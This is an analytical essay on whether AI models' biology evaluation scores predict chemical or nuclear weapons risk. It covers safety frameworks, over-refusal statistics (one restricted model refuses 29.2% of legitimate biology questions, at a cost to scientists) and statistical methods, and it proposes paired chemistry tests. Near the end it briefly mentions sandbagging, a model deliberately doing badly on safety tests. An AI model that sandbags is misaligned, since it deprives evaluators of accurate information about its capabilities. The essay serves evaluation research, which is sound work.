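A ranking of models on biology should carry over to other fields more reliably when one company builds a larger and a smaller model in the same way. The two models probably share much of their training data, which removes one of the main reasons their ranking might differ between fields. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model at the time, beat Nova Pro on all four of its automated tests, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP.

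A profile of a model's abilities, instead of a single score, might also predict its performance in chemistry. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that ordinary benchmark results transfer poorly to new tasks. It rates how much of each ability a question requires, and uses 15 models' results on 63 tasks to estimate each model's strengths. These profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than methods that ignored what the questions required. A similar method could separate a biology score into knowledge and reasoning, and reasoning would presumably carry over to chemistry better. It still wouldn't measure any ability that the biology questions don't require, such as planning a reaction route.

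### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Some of these inferences fail for nuclear weapons because OpenAI hasn't set a nuclear threshold, so a biology result can't show that a model is above or below it. Even if there were one, the biology tests would probably do a poor job of separating models above it from models below it. In an invented example, the tests come out high for 80% of models above the nuclear threshold and 60% of those below it. Someone who initially put the chance that a model was above the threshold at 10% would raise it to about 13% after a high result or lower it to about 5% after a low one, and neither change would justify a different decision.

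Nuclear safeguards don't depend on the inference, though. OpenAI builds safeguards against requests for help building nuclear weapons and tests how well its models refuse them, without first establishing what the models can do. Anthropic's classifier for nuclear conversations works the same way. Developers could do the same for chemistry, with safeguards that apply whatever the biology tests find.

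A jump in a model's biology scores can still be a reason to ask a body such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate the model's nuclear capability. A jump in physics, engineering and programming scores would be a stronger reason, and those scores would also be a better basis for ranking two models by how much they might help a weapons programme.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues is a direct counterexample to clearing a model of radiological weapons risk on the basis of its biology results, but a trial of one model can't show how often that inference fails.

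### The case for a combined category

The best argument for judging biology and chemistry together is that good tests are expensive and few people can run them. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, manually checked the more than 2,000 who registered, and ended with 527 usable participants. They recruited about a dozen technical experts for each of the four fields, plus 32 specialists in terrorism and security, and each plan received four to six assessments. They describe the cost of this expert review as a significant constraint and suggest that AI systems might do the first round of scoring. A company that can run only one such trial before a release would have good reason to choose biology, and a joint category at least ensures that someone considers chemical safeguards when the biology results get worse.

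When a model's biology rating is high, the combined category errs toward caution about chemical weapons. Without a joint verdict, there might well be no chemical verdict and no chemical safeguards. A weak proxy that leads to too much caution is better than a separate category that nobody has the staff to test.

Restricting what a model will answer also denies help to scientists with legitimate questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer. On the test of tacit knowledge in biology, according to Infobae, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, whereas Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. A scientist using Astra therefore loses a good deal of help. These questions lie close to dangerous work, so refusals in everyday research are presumably rarer. OpenAI reduces the loss by giving approved organisations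 access to Rosalind, which remains classified as High. It is unknown how much help chemists would lose, and if their model was never dangerous in chemistry, they would lose it for no benefit.

Safeguards built mainly around biology may also miss chemical misuse. A High verdict commits a company to protecting against such misuse, but it is no evidence that the protection works. GPT-4o, for instance, refused most of the biology questions in one set of dangerous requests but few of the chemistry ones. A developer that relies on a joint verdict should test its filters separately on chemical requests, which costs much less than an uplift trial.

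A joint label can hide how little of an assessment concerns chemistry. Meta defines two levels of concern for its "Chemical & Biological" section. The lower covers medium-impact biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill. The higher covers only high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people, so a model that greatly helped an expert chemist wouldn't reach the higher level on that basis.

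Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns against this use of a shared label. Reynolds's example is legal research, where a test and a law firm's work both involve "legal tasks", but the tasks are quite different. To prevent this confusion, Reynolds proposes that evaluators write down the same five things about the test and the conclusion. For a biology test and a conclusion about chemical weapons, the list might look like this.

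| | The biology test | The conclusion about chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| System | A version of the model that rarely refuses | The released model, with whatever search or planning tools the user adds |
| Tasks | Questions on virology and laboratory protocols | Planning a route, scaling up, handling a toxic substance |
| Conditions | Written questions, no materials | A real workshop and scarce materials |
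| Outcome | Share of correct answers | Whether a novice ends up with a weapon |
| Period | The weeks before release | As long as anyone uses the model |

Every row of the table shows a difference, and each difference needs either evidence that it doesn't matter or new data that account for it. Reynolds also shows that two sound findings may not combine. Suppose that biology scores predict chemistry scores, and chemistry scores predict how much novices gain from a model. Biology scores predict novices' gains by this route only if, among models with the same chemistry score, those gains don't depend on the biology score. That could easily be false. For example, models that are strong in biology might earn their chemistry marks on toxins, while the others earn theirs on synthesis. Two models with equal chemistry scores would then give a maker of nerve agents very different help.

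### What personnel psychology learned about reusing a test

Employers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. An employer that uses an aptitude test to choose clerks may want to know whether it also works for mechanics. Psychologists call a test's correlation with later job performance its validity. Validity generalization is the study of whether validity carries over to other jobs and workplaces. *The Synthesis of Regression Slopes in Meta-Analysis* (2008) briefly describes this field.

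The correlations employers found between test scores and job performance varied so much that many psychologists thought each workplace needed its own study. From 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of the variation was a statistical artifact. The studies were small, supervisors rated performance inconsistently, and employers could compare only the people they had hired, who resembled each other. After correcting for these effects, Schmidt and Hunter found that tests of general mental ability predicted performance in almost every job.

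The same corrections can make biology look like a better proxy. Suppose a biology test and a chemistry test have a correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. (All three numbers are invented.) The correlation between the underlying abilities is then 0.5 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.67. Random error may therefore partly explain why the correlation between BioLP-Bench and WMDP chemistry is only 0.54.

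But a developer has to act on the noisy biology score it has. It can reasonably correct for errors in the chemistry test, because it cares about the model's real chemical ability, but it can't correct for errors in the biology test. Correcting for the chemistry errors alone gives 0.5 ÷ √0.8, or about 0.56, which is much closer to the original figure.

The approach has had critics for decades, and *The Synthesis of Regression Slopes in Meta-Analysis* cites Larry Hedges's 1988 paper as an example. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had overcorrected for the similarity of the people employers hire. They estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in Schmidt and Hunter's best-known estimate. The dispute matters when comparing AI models because the correlation between biology and chemistry results was 0.86 across all the models that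 Shanghai AI Lab tested but 0.57 among the best of them. The lower figure is more relevant to a choice between flagships.

Personnel psychologists could also check their tests against how well people did the job. AI evaluators can't do this for chemical weapons, so the biology and chemistry tests are both predictors, and a strong correlation between them can't show that either predicts real danger.

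### When a result can move to a new setting

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a different population, a property they call transportability. In their method, a researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each mechanism that differs between the two settings. As Reynolds summarises it, the diagram shows whether experiments in the old setting, together with observations in the new one, are enough to determine an effect in the new one.

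In the simplest case, the settings differ only in the mix of people. The researcher then measures the effect in each group and weights the groups by their share in the new setting:

effect in the new setting = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share in the new setting)

This applies to uplift, which is a causal effect. For example, a model in a biology trial might raise the success rate by 25 percentage points among novices who lack a good written guide and by 5 points among those who have one. If a fifth of the novices lack a guide, the overall uplift is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 points. If the only difference in chemistry were that three-fifths of novices lack a guide, the uplift there would be 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17 points, and a developer could calculate this without running a chemistry trial.

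The calculation is valid only if a guide helps a novice chemist exactly as much as it helps a novice biologist. Danzig's contrast between chemistry and growing bacteria suggests that it doesn't. If so, advice leads to success differently in the two fields, and correcting for this requires chemistry data because no reweighting of the biology results can do it.

General ability raises both biology and chemistry scores, which is why they move together. A filter that removes only biology texts from the training data affects only the biology score, so it changes the link between biology and chemistry but not the link between general ability and chemistry. After filtering, a developer would do better to predict chemistry scores from general science and reasoning tests than from biology tests. If the filter also removed some chemistry, such as texts about toxins, neither link would be reliable and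 the developer would have to test chemistry again.

### A small chemistry test

Both literatures point to the same remedy, measuring the link between biology and chemistry on real models and measuring it again when something that could break it changes. The models have to be substantially different from one another. A single model provides only one biology score and one chemistry score, which isn't enough to tell whether one predicts the other. Several versions of one model are only slightly better, because they share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

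About 20 models would be a reasonable number. If the sample correlation were 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten models and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. A single developer could reach 20 by adding open-weight models to its own current and older ones.

Some developers already run tests in both fields. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) tests the model on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP and compares it with two other Nova models. It also uses the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI uses and a set of chemical images, for which experts wrote both safe and dangerous prompts. A chemistry test similar in form to the biology ones, with questions about failed reactions, reaction routes and scaling up, is missing. Its questions could all be about harmless compounds.

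The test doesn't need to be long. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that with 100 questions from a broad academic exam, every method it tested for selecting questions could detect differences in ability of five points or less, even on a fresh set of questions. The chemistry scores in Shanghai AI Lab's data spread over 26 points, so 100 questions could separate strong models from weak ones, but not models with similar scores. A test of troubleshooting might need more questions than a multiple-choice exam, since experts have to judge the answers.

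Experts also have to take the chemistry test, as they did for OpenAI's biology thresholds, because otherwise nobody will know which score should count as high.

Models' scores are comparable only if the models are tested under the same conditions, and small differences can change the results. In October, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's biology results for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had given web search to Astra but not to the comparison models. Refusals can also distort comparisons. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives Astra 90% on the test of tacit knowledge and Rosalind 85%. The two models share the same parameters, so this method probably credits Astra with some answers it would have got wrong. Testing a version of each model that rarely refuses would avoid the problem.

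Even a modest chemistry test would add a lot of evidence to a low biology result. Suppose that 80% of models above the chemical threshold score high on it, as do 10% of the rest. In the invented example, a low score would reduce the chance of chemical danger from 12.5% to about 3%. For a model with filtered biology, the chance would fall from 40% to about 13%, which is probably still too high to stop testing. These figures assume that the two tests err independently. A model that deliberately did badly on safety tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, would get misleadingly low scores on both.

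A developer should repeat the paired tests after filtering or unlearning, after adding extended reasoning, and after specialised training in either science. It could then compare the new model's chemistry score with the range predicted from its biology score. A score outside that range would suggest that the earlier relationship between the scores no longer holds for models trained that way. The developer should also keep the results for each question, since the average can stay the same while a model gets better at recalling facts and worse at planning syntheses.

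A developer that gave this test to every new model would no longer need biology results to predict chemistry scores. It would still need them as a proxy when evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, is too expensive to collect in both fields. The paired biology and chemistry scores would help it judge whether to apply a biology trial's results to chemistry.
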